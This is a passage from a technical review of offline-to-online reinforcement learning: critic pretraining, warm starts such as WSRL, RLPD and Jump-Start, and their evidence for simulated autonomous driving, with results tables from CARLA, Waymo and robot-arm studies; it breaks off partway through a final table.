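They also found that without old data, the value estimates for new states fall at first. The target for a new transition uses the pretrained critic's value for the next state and action, which CQL has made very low if that pair is unfamiliar. If the next state is truly worth 5 but the critic estimates 2, and the step has no reward, the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The current state's value then also falls to about 2, followed by the value of the state before it. If CQL's penalty stays on, it lowers the values of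 unfamiliar actions further. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral", and by the time the estimates recover, the actor has lost its skill. Cal-QL reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because its floor applies only to states in the dataset.

Keeping the old data has drawbacks too. In controlled tests with CQL, *ANCHOR* (2026) separates the effect of the data from that of CQL's penalty. Removing the old data often caused a sharp early drop in performance, while keeping the penalty limited how good the policy eventually became. Zhou and colleagues also found that Cal-QL with its old data learned more slowly than RLPD, which uses no pretraining.

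*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces RLPD, short for reinforcement learning with prior data. RLPD draws half of every batch from the logs and makes three other changes to soft actor-critic. It doesn't need a pessimism penalty or a cloning term.

The most important change is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic so that their overall size stays fixed whatever the input. If ψ(s,a) is the normalised signal and w holds the weights of the final layer, then

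$$|Q(s,a)|=\left|w^{\top}\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))\right|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\psi(s,a)\rVert\le\lVert w\rVert$$

Relu replaces negative numbers with zero, which cannot make the signal larger. So even for an action far outside the data, the critic's value cannot exceed the size of its final weights. The value may still be wrong, but it can't grow without limit as it passes from one target to the next.

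RLPD also trains a large group of critics and can compute each target from the lower estimate of a randomly chosen pair, which reduces overestimation. It makes many updates for every new step, so rewards in the logs spread quickly to earlier states. Ball and colleagues report up to 2.5 times the performance of earlier methods. Without these additions, soft actor-critic with old data scored only 23 in the table above. When Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL the same critic design and 20 updates per step, it generally matched or beat RLPD's final performance and lost less performance during online training.

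RLPD's disadvantage is that it starts with a random policy, which has to act badly before it improves. This is harmless in a fast simulator but unacceptable in a real car.

### A warm-up phase with the frozen policy

Zhou and colleagues wanted to discard the logs without losing the pretrained skill. Their method, which they call Warm-Start RL (WSRL) and published at the ICLR conference in 2025, has three steps:

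1. Load the pretrained actor and critic, usually from Cal-QL, and put the logs aside.
2. Let the actor act for 5,000 steps with its weights frozen, and store the transitions in an empty replay buffer.
3. Train both networks with soft actor-critic on the buffer and on new data, without any pessimism penalty or cloning term. Use ten critics, layer normalisation in both networks and four updates per step.

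The frozen policy's data covers the states it reaches and the actions it takes, so the critic can correct its estimates there before the actor has moved far. Without the warm-up phase, WSRL did worse or varied much more between runs. Filling the buffer with 5,000 transitions from the old dataset worked less well than filling it with transitions from the frozen policy.

On seven tasks without old data, WSRL learned faster and reached higher final performance than the other methods. Its policy got worse at first but recovered quickly, while several of the other methods never recovered from their early drop. WSRL also matched or outperformed methods that kept the old data, including RLPD.

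Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to insert a plastic block with pegs into a frame. The offline dataset held about 17,000 transitions, and the pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and seven minutes of online training, it succeeded in all 20. A version of RLPD for real robots, with the same data in its buffer, succeeded in none after 50 minutes. The comparison covers only one task and 20 trials, but it shows that a warm start can save a lot of time where steps are slow to collect.

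For driving, 5,000 warm-up steps would probably be too few. That is about eight minutes of driving, or 55 nine-second scenes. A cloned policy that collides in 4.6% of scenes, like the baseline in the GIGAFLOW paper, would crash two or three times in that time. A better policy might not crash at all, and the critic would then begin online training with almost no examples of the outcome that matters most. In a fast simulator, researchers could run a warm-up phase a thousand times longer.

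For robots controlled by large vision-language models, *FORCE* (2026) adds a small batch of the policy's own attempts to the old data and trains the critic on the mixture with a conservative penalty before full online training starts.

Discarding the logs can also harm the actor directly. Some methods keep a cloning term in the actor's loss during online training. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the logs are gone, this term makes the actor copy the agent's own recent behaviour, which soon erases the pretrained behaviour. Stopping the copying and keeping the original clone frozen as an anchor substantially improved three algorithms on seven groups of simulated tasks.

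The choice between keeping the pretrained weights, as in WSRL, and keeping the recorded data, as in RLPD, may depend on whether the policy or the data performs better. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes comparing the pretrained policy's performance with that of the dataset and staying close to the better one. Human drivers crash far less often than policies cloned from them, so for most driving logs this rule would mean keeping the data.

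### Handing over control gradually

Another way to avoid the drop is to keep the pretrained policy in control for part of each episode. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a fixed guide policy acts for the first h steps, and a second, still-learning policy acts for the rest. At first the guide acts for almost the whole episode. When the combined performance reaches a threshold, h shrinks and the learner takes over a little earlier.

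In a nine-second scene of 90 steps, for example, the clone might drive the first 80 steps and the learner the last ten. The learner then starts from sensible positions, such as a car waiting at a junction, and has only one second to make mistakes. Once it handles that second well, it takes over two seconds before the end, and so on.

Uchendu and colleagues explain the benefit of the guide with a "combination lock" problem, in which only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. With two choices per step and 20 steps, random actions succeed about once in a million attempts. If the guide gets as far as the last step, the learner succeeds about half the time and can then practice taking over at earlier and earlier steps. They prove that the data needed grows polynomially with the length of the task, instead of exponentially, provided the guide visits the states that an optimal policy would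 visit, even if it doesn't choose the right actions there.

Deciding when to shrink h is the difficult part. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues found that no single tolerance for a performance drop worked well everywhere, and that good starting policies needed a stricter tolerance than poor ones. Testing several tolerances would repeatedly risk the drop that the method is supposed to prevent.

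Their replacement, Automatic Jump-Start, trains an additional critic to estimate the combined policy's performance and compares that estimate with the guide's performance. The estimate is less noisy than an average of a few recent episodes, so the method needs no tolerance setting. The guide also keeps learning slowly with a cautious offline algorithm. Over nine combinations of simulated robot and dataset, with 15 runs each, the final improvement was similar to soft actor-critic's, but performance degraded much less during training.

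The hand-over can remain partial, though. When the starting policy was nearly optimal, the learner ended up controlling fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in each episode. This is sensible for safety, but most of the behaviour still comes from the offline algorithm. Driving complicates the hand-over because the hard part of a scene may come in the middle, and continuous driving has no last step to work backwards from.

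Zhou and colleagues compared WSRL with a version of Jump-Start that had a pretrained learner and many updates per step. The two did equally well on robot-hand tasks, but Jump-Start did much worse on the maze and kitchen tasks. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because Jump-Start, unlike WSRL, does not carry over the critic.

### Is it worth pretraining the critic?

Dropping the pretrained critic would remove one source of trouble when online training begins. In July 2026, Dong and colleagues compared pretrained and fresh critics on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using the same cloned actor in every run. The pretrained critic gave little or no improvement, and on several tasks it slowed learning. In the few cases where it helped early on, the benefit disappeared as training continued. The result was the same with 20 updates per step and when they used RLPD as the online algorithm.

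Their explanation is that the pretrained critic estimates the value of the old policy, while online training needs the value of the improved one. To measure the difference, they trained ten critics alongside policies that solved the task almost perfectly, then checked how often the pretrained critic also ranked a near-perfect policy's action above the clone's. Even when the clone succeeded nearly every time, the two kinds of critic ranked actions somewhat differently. Three ways of improving the pretrained critic further on the offline data did not close the gap.

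A single policy also produces very similar actions in the same state. A critic trained on these actions learns how good the state is but little about which action is better. Dong and colleagues therefore train several policies on the same demonstrations, let each one act, and put all the results in the replay buffer. This improved performance by 26% on average over a pretrained critic. Five additional policies worked best, even though the total number of trajectories stayed the same.

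Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in August in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*. They clone the actor, start with a fresh critic, and train both on the offline data for 10,000 updates before going online. This warm-up is 0.5% of all training steps and takes about 30 seconds on one GPU. Unlike WSRL's warm-up, it needs no new data.

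They applied the method to four existing algorithms in eight groups of robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. The gains were clearest when the arm had to place three cubes. On a light puzzle, one algorithm's success rate rose from below 0.4 to about 0.7. Many other comparisons were ties, including nearly all on the three tasks with human demonstrations.

The experiment also changes how the actor is trained in three of the four algorithms. Their usual offline stage trains the actor with the critic's help, whereas the new method uses only behavior cloning, so some of the difference could come from the actor. The fourth algorithm uses behavior cloning either way, so it is the cleanest test of the critic, and its gains were moderate. The warm-up also briefly pretrains the critic on the same data, so the results show that a short fit to the old data can be better than a long one, but not that the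 critic should start online training with random weights. Li and colleagues found that training could be unstable without any warm-up.

Both studies also kept the old data in the replay buffer, so a fresh critic could quickly learn from it what a pretrained critic had already learned. When the logs are no longer available, only the pretrained critic's weights retain that information about value. In WSRL, which doesn't use the old data during online training, loading the pretrained critic sped up learning in the mazes, where the pretraining data covered many routes, but made no difference in some other tasks.

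### The case for a pretrained critic

A good actor combined with a random critic can fail badly. Uchendu and colleagues trained a policy to medium performance, replaced its critic with a fresh one and continued training. The policy got steadily worse because the actor was trained on the new critic's values, which were meaningless at first. Wexler and colleagues found a smaller drop when they loaded the old critic, the old replay buffer or both along with the actor. But that critic came from an earlier online run, whose data included plenty of bad actions. Logs of careful human driving don't, so this result is weaker evidence for pretraining on logs than it seems.

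Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, give a theoretical reason to care about the critic's accuracy. They describe actor-critic training as an approximate form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and switching to the actions that the evaluation favours. If both steps were exact, the procedure would be equivalent to Newton's method, which closes in on the solution faster and faster as it gets near. A good warm start would then need only a few more rounds. In practice, each round adds errors:

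$$v^{\hat\pi_{t+1}}=v^{\pi_{t+1}}+\mathcal{E}_{c,t}+\mathcal{E}_{a,t}$$

The left side is the value of the policy that training produces, and the first term on the right is the value of the policy that exact updates would produce. The other two terms are the critic and actor errors, and each round starts from the errors of the last. If these errors are biased, meaning they do not average to zero, the policy stays some distance from the best one, however good the warm start was.

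This result supports preparing the critic carefully, but not any particular way of doing it. A pessimistic critic from CQL is biased by design, and an untrained critic is wrong in every state. The critic needs to estimate the current policy's value accurately during the updates, which is also the purpose of WSRL's warm-up phase.

The robot-arm results may not carry over to driving. Demonstrations of lifting a block all end in success, so a newly initialized critic learns the reward from the old data within a few thousand updates. Driving logs contain almost no informative events when the reward punishes crashes. Pretraining the critic on them would teach it little about danger, however long it ran, and the crashes would have to come from the simulator.

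There is also no reliable way to predict which pretrained policy will improve online. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore train several candidates offline and divide a limited number of online steps among them, giving more to those that do well or have had little testing. A similar trial with pretrained and fresh critics would take little time in a fast driving simulator.

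### Moving to PPO

Most of the methods above continue online with soft actor-critic or a relative of it, which uses a Q critic, but most large-scale driving simulators use PPO, which needs a V critic. PPO cannot use a pretrained Q network directly, because that network estimates the value of a specific action in a state, while PPO needs the value of the state under the current policy. Researchers can train a new V network to match the average of Q over the actor's own actions, but errors in Q then carry over to V. In the CQL example from the previous section, V would be about 0.11 too low.

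An error of this kind does less harm in PPO than in soft actor-critic. PPO evaluates an action using r + γV(s′) − V(s). If V is too low by 0.11 in every state, the two errors almost cancel, leaving an error of only 0.11 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0011. A crash has no next state, so the full 0.11 error remains, but this is small compared with the penalty of −1. Errors that differ from state to state do not cancel, and they are likely where the logs contain little data.

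PPO also never uses the critic to rate untried actions. It only makes small adjustments to the probability of actions the policy has just taken. This probably explains why Wexler and colleagues did not see the same collapse with PPO and two other on-policy methods. Dong and colleagues tested only off-policy methods, so their doubts about pretrained critics may not apply to PPO.

PPO can still lose the benefit of a pretrained policy if its critic starts out random. Suppose the untrained critic gives 0.3 for one state and −0.2 for the next. A harmless step then gets an advantage estimate of about −0.5, half as bad as a crash, and PPO makes a good action less likely. Across a batch, such errors can outweigh the few steps that mattered.

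The simplest remedy is to train the critic before the actor changes. *EVPO* (2026) does this for language models that solve two grid puzzles. Only the critic learns for the first 200 training steps, and then normal PPO begins. This improved results on both puzzles. Ignoring the critic at first and comparing each outcome with the batch average instead also improved results on both.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh et al., 2026) applies the same idea to robots. The method clones the actor from expert demonstrations, lets it act, adds up the rewards that follow each state, and trains the critic, V, to predict these sums. The critic therefore estimates the returns of the cloned policy, mistakes included, rather than those of the expert. On 15 simulated tasks, pretraining both networks improved sample efficiency by 86.1% on average over no pretraining,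 and by 30.9% over pretraining only the actor.

A driving version would let the cloned policy drive recorded scenes in the simulator and fit V to the results. The logs would then train only the actor, and the critic would learn from simulated driving, including the clone's crashes. A V network can also be converted into a Q network. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) trains V on a cloned actor's own attempts and copies it into a Q network that gives every action in a state the same value. That critic starts online training with a reasonable estimate for each state and without wrongly ranking any action above another.

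## How much have warm starts helped driving policies in simulation?

In the clearest published case, pretraining on recorded drives cut the online training a driving policy needed by about two-thirds. Yu and colleagues trained cars to cross an intersection without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, and performance became stable after about 250 episodes with pretraining, compared with more than 800 without it. Most other driving studies have no run from scratch, so their published gains show how much online training improves a pretrained policy, not how much pretraining helps online training.

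### One intersection, with and without pretraining

Yu and colleagues used recorded drives from inD, a dataset of drone footage of German intersections. They sorted the drives into left turns, right turns and straight crossings, and trained separate networks for each with CQL plus a behaviour-cloning term. After this stage, the policies scored about 12% above the average recorded behaviour on the offline reward, but none of them had yet driven, even in simulation.

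Online training used multi-agent PPO, in which several cars learn together and share one critic. One to three controlled cars crossed an intersection on a built-in CARLA map, among pedestrians and other cars driven by CARLA's traffic software. A simulated roadside unit tracked every road user and sent commands to the controlled cars, which made the task easier than driving with one car's sensors.

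*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the control run. It had the same network structure and settings as the online stage of the full method, so only the initial weights differed. The pretrained run began with a much higher reward and reached high success rates much sooner. A third run was pretrained but had no separate policies for the three manoeuvres and no attention layers, which help a network relate road users to each other. It took about 500 episodes to reach high success rates.

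The finished policy crossed the intersection in about 5.5 seconds and made ten decisions a second, so 550 fewer episodes saved each car roughly 30,000 decisions, or 50 minutes of driving. This conversion is rough because crashes and timeouts change the length of an episode. PufferDrive trains on that many steps in a tenth of a second. On a real car, they would take 50 minutes, with a poorly trained policy driving through an intersection.

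It is not clear which weights produced the saving. The critic cannot have been transferred whole, because the offline stage produces six Q networks, two for each manoeuvre, while the online stage uses a single V network for all the cars. The actors were not exact copies either, because they had new attention layers. The higher reward at the start must come from the actors, since a critic does not affect driving until the first update. The result is therefore good evidence for warm-starting the actor but very little evidence about the critic.

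It is also stronger evidence about speed than about final quality. In 10,000 test episodes per setting, the finished policy failed once with one controlled car, three times with two and twice with three. Autoware, an open-source driving system that follows hand-written rules, failed in 5.31% of episodes with one car. But the results table omits the policy trained from scratch, which the earlier paper describes as approaching similar reliability later. Yu and colleagues do not report how many training runs the curves are based on, so part of the gap between 250 and 800 could be luck.

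### Pretraining both networks on 6,000 hours of driving

Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Is All You Need* that a warm start significantly sped up training compared with starting from scratch. They pretrained an actor and a V critic, which shared the layers that process the scene, on up to 6,000 hours of human driving in San Francisco. The actor learned to copy the recorded actions, and the critic learned to predict the discounted rewards that followed each recorded state. PPO then continued training both for about 2 billion agent steps, with the other road users replayed from logs.

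The cloned policy collided or left its route in 21.4% of 10-second test scenes, and PPO cut this to 1.06%. The critic must have greatly overestimated the clone's returns when PPO began, because it had been trained on drivers who rarely failed. PPO still reduced the failures quickly, which fits its tolerance of critic errors that are similar from one state to the next.

Harmel and colleagues also gave the critic, but not the actor, the distance to the goal. When the actor had this input, the policy learned to drive into dangerous situations just before the goal, where the episode would end before the danger had any consequences.

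The 20-fold drop in failures shows the effect of 2 billion steps of PPO, but not whether those steps had to start from a clone. The self-play agents of Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues started from random weights and learned to reach nearly all their goals in as many steps. The paper's headline figure, a failure rate 57% below the previous best, doesn't isolate the effect of the warm start either. It compares the policy with results that Lu and colleagues obtained on Waymo's private scenes, where a plain clone failed in only 3.64% of cases. The paper's own clone failed almost six times as often, which suggests that the models or the test conditions differ too much for a direct comparison.

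### How much room is left in a fast simulator

*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much a warm start could still add when the policy receives positions and speeds directly. It extends Waymax with training code, and its benchmark trains a clone and a soft actor-critic policy separately, with neither starting from the other. The soft actor-critic policy trained for 36 hours on one modest GPU and completed 97.44% of Waymo validation scenes without a collision, a road departure or a red-light violation, compared with 79.42% for the clone.

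The recorded drivers scored 98.06%, because errors in the data make some good drives look like failures. So a warm start could add about 0.6 percentage points on this measure. Charraut and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds and kept the best policy. In a related experiment with the same algorithm, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.28 points, so a study would need many runs to detect an improvement of about 0.6 points.

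The clone was comfortable in 93% of scenes by V-Max's measure of acceleration, compared with 53% for soft actor-critic and 80% for the recorded drivers. Cloning can therefore teach a human manner of driving that this reward did not, although online training may remove it again. The clone was much worse than soft actor-critic at recovering from errors. When the researchers disturbed the first second of each drive in a sample of 294 scenes, the clone's success fell from 84.6% to 35.2%, while soft actor-critic's fell only from 97.4% to 94.5%. An actor cloned in this way would begin online training able to drive normally but often unable to recover from errors.

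V-Max can also load Argoverse 2 scenes, but its published experiments use Waymo and nuPlan. No study appears to have pretrained both an actor and a critic on Argoverse and then trained them online. Findings from Waymo data may not carry over to Argoverse. In V-Max, a policy trained on nuPlan completed 95.3% of nuPlan scenes but only 76.8% of Waymo scenes.

### Fine-tuning a model of traffic

The study with the most informative control on public data trained simulated traffic, not a single car. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, started from MotionLM, a transformer that predicts how every road user in a scene will move. They cloned it on 486,000 Waymo scenes, then let it control up to 128 road users per scene. Each road user received the reward

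$$r=-\,\lVert\text{position}-\text{logged position}\rVert-\lambda\,[\text{collision}]$$

where the last term is 1 if the road user overlaps another and 0 otherwise. They updated the model with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes an action more likely when a high return followed it. REINFORCE needs no critic, so only the actor carried over.

The table shows how a small model with a million weights scored on Waymo's test of realistic traffic. Higher scores mean the simulated traffic looks more like the recordings.

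| Training | Overall | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 0.490 | 0.544 | 0.525 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.320 | 0.239 | 0.164 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 0.597 | 0.863 | 0.804 |
| Recorded drives | 0.722 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Without cloning, the model did little better than a rule that keeps every road user at constant velocity (0.287). Pretraining helped far more here than at the CARLA intersection, where the policy trained from scratch eventually learned to cross.

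The gap probably overstates what a warm start is worth. Peng and colleagues give only one learning rate for the reinforcement learning stage, 0.000005, which suits small corrections to a trained model but would make learning from random weights very slow. GIGAFLOW's self-play policy, trained without human driving data, scored 0.62 on Waymo's test, slightly above the 0.608 of the best fine-tuned model here, which has ten million weights. Enough experience can therefore make up for not starting from a cloned policy, even on a measure of human likeness.

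Most of the gain from the online stage also came from practising imitation while dealing with the results of earlier errors. With λ = 0, the reward has no collision penalty and depends only on how close each road user stays to its recorded path. Training with this reward still improved the collision score from 0.544 to 0.834, compared with 0.863 for the best penalty weight. Peng and colleagues report a single score per model, with no spread between training runs.

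Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RIFT*, later brought closed-loop fine-tuning of traffic agents to a physics-based simulator.

### Camera-based policies

Warm starts could help camera-based policies most, because each step is slow. Evidence is also scarcest for these policies, because researchers treat pretraining as necessary and don't test training without it. Charraut and colleagues note that the learning signal from reinforcement learning is too weak to train the large networks needed for perception.

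#### RAD: practice in reconstructed streets

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, first trained a camera-based policy to imitate 2,000 hours of expert human driving, to avoid an unstable start to reinforcement learning. They then picked 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic and reconstructed each one with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can quickly render from new viewpoints. They trained the policy with PPO in 3,968 of these scenes and tested it in the other 337. Other road users repeated their recorded movements.

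The camera image encoder and the planning network carried over and kept learning, while the rest of the perception system stayed frozen. The critic is a set of extra outputs on the planning network. As in *MindDrive*, these outputs probably began with no estimate of value.

Gao and colleagues varied the mixture of PPO and imitation updates after pretraining. The policy collided in 22.9% of test scenes (77 collisions) with imitation alone, 14.3% (48) with PPO alone, and 8.9% (30) with four PPO updates for every imitation update. The difference between imitation alone and the four-to-one mixture is far too large to be due to chance, but the mixture's lead over an eight-to-one ratio, which had a 12.5% collision rate, could be. Every run started from the same pretrained policy, so the experiment measures what online training and continued imitation add to a policy already trained by imitation.

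The same paper also shows that a good starting policy is not enough, since ordinary PPO could not improve it with the amount of practice available. RAD adds loss terms to PPO that act on the whole range of actions, not only the one the car took, so a collision ahead makes every slower action more likely and every faster one less likely. Without these terms, the policy collided in 24.9% of scenes, slightly more than with imitation alone.

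#### CLEAR: small corrections to a frozen model

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pretrained model fixed and trains a small network to correct it. The pretrained model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text and outputs a planned path and speed. It learned by imitation from about 215 hours of simulated driving (3.1 million samples at four per second), so the warm start does not use real-world logs. The correction network shifts the path sideways at four points ahead of the car and adjusts the target speed. If all corrections are zero, the car drives exactly as the pretrained model would.

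Shi and colleagues trained the corrections with PPO in 64 parallel copies of CARLA. Training on 100 million samples took about six days, with 32 older GPUs running the simulators and eight newer ones running the model. They judged it infeasible to train a model of this size from scratch, so they had no such control to compare against. They tested the policy on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres. The driving score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions.

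| Online samples | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 18.4 | 0 of 36 |
| 10 million | 12.7 | 0 of 36 |
| 40 million | 25.3 | 5 of 36 |
| 100 million | 39.9 | 9 of 36 |

After 10 million samples, or about 14 hours of training at the full run's speed, the policy was worse than the one it started from. The 10-million-sample run also used much smaller batches, and Shi and colleagues say it failed to converge, so the table does not separate the effect of batch size from that of experience. It does show that bad corrections can make a policy worse than its starting point even when the pretrained weights are frozen.

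One comparison gives a rough estimate of how much part of the warm start helped. Shi and colleagues replaced the model's planned path with a new network that outputs steering and acceleration directly, and kept the frozen layers that interpret the images. This version scored 33.9, so reusing the pretrained path added about six points of the total gain of 21.5. Some of those six points could instead come from the type of action, since adjusting a path may be easier to learn than steering.

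The gain also depends on how weak the cloned policy is. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes that is easier for these models, a closely related model trained only by imitation scored 85.1, and the version of CLEAR built on the same language model scored 85.9.

#### CRAFT: four ways to fine-tune the same planners

In *CRAFT*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare several online methods that start from the same weights. They took three camera-based planners already trained by imitation, froze the layers that process images, and fine-tuned only the planning layers in CARLA. The table gives the driving scores on Bench2Drive.

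| Planner | Pretrained | PPO | GRPO | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| MindDrive | 62.6 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 67.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 71.1 |

PPO added only 0.1 to 2.0 points because crashes and other informative events are rare. GRPO learns more from each state by scoring a group of candidate trajectories relative to each other. If three candidates score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.2, 0 and +1.2, so the policy learns about all three after driving only one. The scores come from short simulated futures, which may mispredict how other road users react.

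CRAFT combines the two kinds of signal. It splits the true advantage of a trajectory τ into the group score and a remainder:

$$A^{\text{real}}(s,\tau)=\Phi(s,\tau)+\Delta(s,\tau)$$

The first term, Φ, comes from the simulated futures and is available in every state. The method estimates the remainder, Δ, from collisions and traffic violations that happen when the car actually drives in CARLA. This helps only if the group scores correlate well enough with the true advantage. If both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is c, the remainder has a variance of 2 − 2c. With c = 0.8 that variance is 0.4, so the remainder is easier to estimate than the full advantage. With c below 0.5 it is harder.

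A third term pulls the policy towards a slowly moving average of its past weights, which starts at the pretrained weights. On SparseDriveV2, that term alone left the score at 66.5. Adding the group scores raised it to 68.4, and adding the real events raised it to 71.1.

Neither CRAFT nor GRPO uses a critic, which avoids the dispute over whether to pretrain one, but their gains are still modest. CRAFT raised the number of successful routes out of 220 from 118 to 124 for HiP-AD, from 89 to 102 for MindDrive and from 100 to 111 for SparseDriveV2. The HiP-AD gain could easily be chance. Gains were also smaller when the training and test scenarios differed. On Bench2Drive, Chen and colleagues raised the driving score by 4.7 points when they also trained on it, but by only 0.6 points when they trained on a different set of CARLA scenarios.

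An example from the paper shows why a pretrained policy can be hard to change. The pretrained SparseDriveV2 gave most of its probability to accelerating through a left turn where a pedestrian was crossing. PPO barely changed this, while CRAFT made braking the most likely choice and kept the original option at a lower probability. A cloned policy that strongly favors one action rarely samples others, so a method that learns only from what the car did gets little evidence that braking is better.

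Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, even on the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues list the pretrained HiP-AD at 73.5 on Bench2Drive, while Shi and colleagues list it at 86.8. Chen and colleagues changed the scenarios and the test procedure, so only comparisons within each paper are safe. The same caution applies to newer work on fine-tuning planners in closed loop, such as *PlannerRFT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses diffusion models.

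### How many studies isolate the warm start?

| Study | Pretraining data | Carried over | Online method | Run from scratch | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | inD drone recordings | actors; critic unclear | multi-agent PPO | yes | stable after about 250 episodes, against more than 800 |
| Harmel and colleagues | 6,000 h, San Francisco | actor and V critic | PPO | yes | faster training; failures from 21.4% to 1.06% |
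| Peng and colleagues | Waymo, 486,000 scenes | actor | REINFORCE | yes | score of 0.597, against 0.320 |
| Gao and colleagues | 2,000 h of human driving | actor; critic's shared layers | PPO plus imitation | no | collisions from 22.9% to 8.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | simulated drives, about 215 h | frozen model | PPO on corrections | no | driving score from 18.4 to 39.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | three planners trained by imitation | actor | CRAFT, GRPO, PPO | no | driving score up by 2.3 to 4.9 points |

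Three of the six studies include a run from random weights, so only their gains can be attributed to the warm start. The last three rows show improvement over the pretrained policy, which measures the effect of online training. No study reports how many training runs its main results come from. This matters most for the intersection study, because its whole finding is a difference between learning curves.

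Pretraining helped in all three controlled comparisons, but each has a limitation. Yu and colleagues measured the time saved, but only at a single intersection, and it is unclear which weights they used. Peng and colleagues measured the quality reached, but their online settings seem to favour the pretrained model. Harmel and colleagues transferred the actor and critic together, so their speed-up doesn't show how much each contributed. No driving study appears to have varied only the critic's starting weights, so the question on which the robotics studies disagree remains untested for driving, even in simulation.

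## Is a warm start the best use of the logs?

A warm start is probably not the best use of the logs for a small network that receives positions and speeds. The best recent policies of this kind start from random weights and use logs to build a fixed model of human driving, to define the reward, or only for their maps. A warm start is still the usual choice for camera-based networks, which need far more compute per training step. No study has compared all these options on equal budgets, so the evidence comes from separate experiments with different networks, simulators and amounts of training.

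### Imitation throughout training

BC-SAC (Lu et al., 2022) adds a behaviour-cloning term, with weight λ, to the actor's objective in soft actor-critic and keeps it there throughout training. In situations that resemble the logs, the cloning term and the critic both guide the actor. Elsewhere the cloning term gives no direct guidance, so the actor relies on the critic. Lu and colleagues alternate eight reinforcement learning updates with one cloning update.

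The data came from more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier predicted how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in a simulation of each segment. The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments by this score. A failure is a collision or a road departure. MGAIL is an imitation method in which the policy learns to match human behaviour while driving in simulation.

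| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Soft actor-critic alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The paper's headline figure, 38% fewer failures than imitation, comes from comparing BC-SAC with MGAIL on the hardest 1% of segments. Compared with plain cloning, the reduction is 55%. Over all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, but the difference is within the spread between runs. BC-SAC also covered less distance, because its reward includes a penalty for risk but nothing for progress. Adding a small progress reward recovered much of the distance without a large loss of safety.

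Some of the remaining failures come from the simulator. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 BC-SAC failures by cause, and in 15 a replayed road user drove into the car after the car left its recorded path. This caused only six of 40 MGAIL failures.

Continuing the cloning updates to the end of training makes forgetting less likely than with a warm start. But researchers have to choose λ, which sets the balance between the cloning and reinforcement learning terms, and Lu and colleagues found that failures rose when either term dominated.

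### A fixed human anchor

The cloning term in BC-SAC applies only to logged states. An anchor, a cloned policy that stays frozen, can suggest an action in any state the new policy reaches. Cornelisse and colleagues call their 2026 version "spiced" self-play, because a very small amount of human data changes the result. Their policy starts from random weights and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|o)\big)\Big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\|\pi)=\sum_a\tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

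Here τ is the anchor, o is what a simulated car observes, and λ is 0.075. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they match. Suppose that, 20 m behind the slower car, the anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and holds its speed with probability 0.1. The divergence is 0.37 for a policy that splits evenly between the two, and 3.8 for one that holds its speed 99% of the time. The penalty discourages the second policy, but a strong enough reward can still override the anchor.

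Cornelisse and colleagues trained the anchor by behavior cloning on 200 nine-second drives by Waymo's recording car, 30 minutes in total. Self-play then ran for 20 billion steps, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or road departure.

The policies were tested on 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes under log replay. A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was ahead and the policy's car was moving towards it. Success means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. The SMART model learns to generate traffic by imitation, and the version used here had extra training in simulation.

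| Policy | Human driving used for imitation | At-fault collisions | Road departures | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
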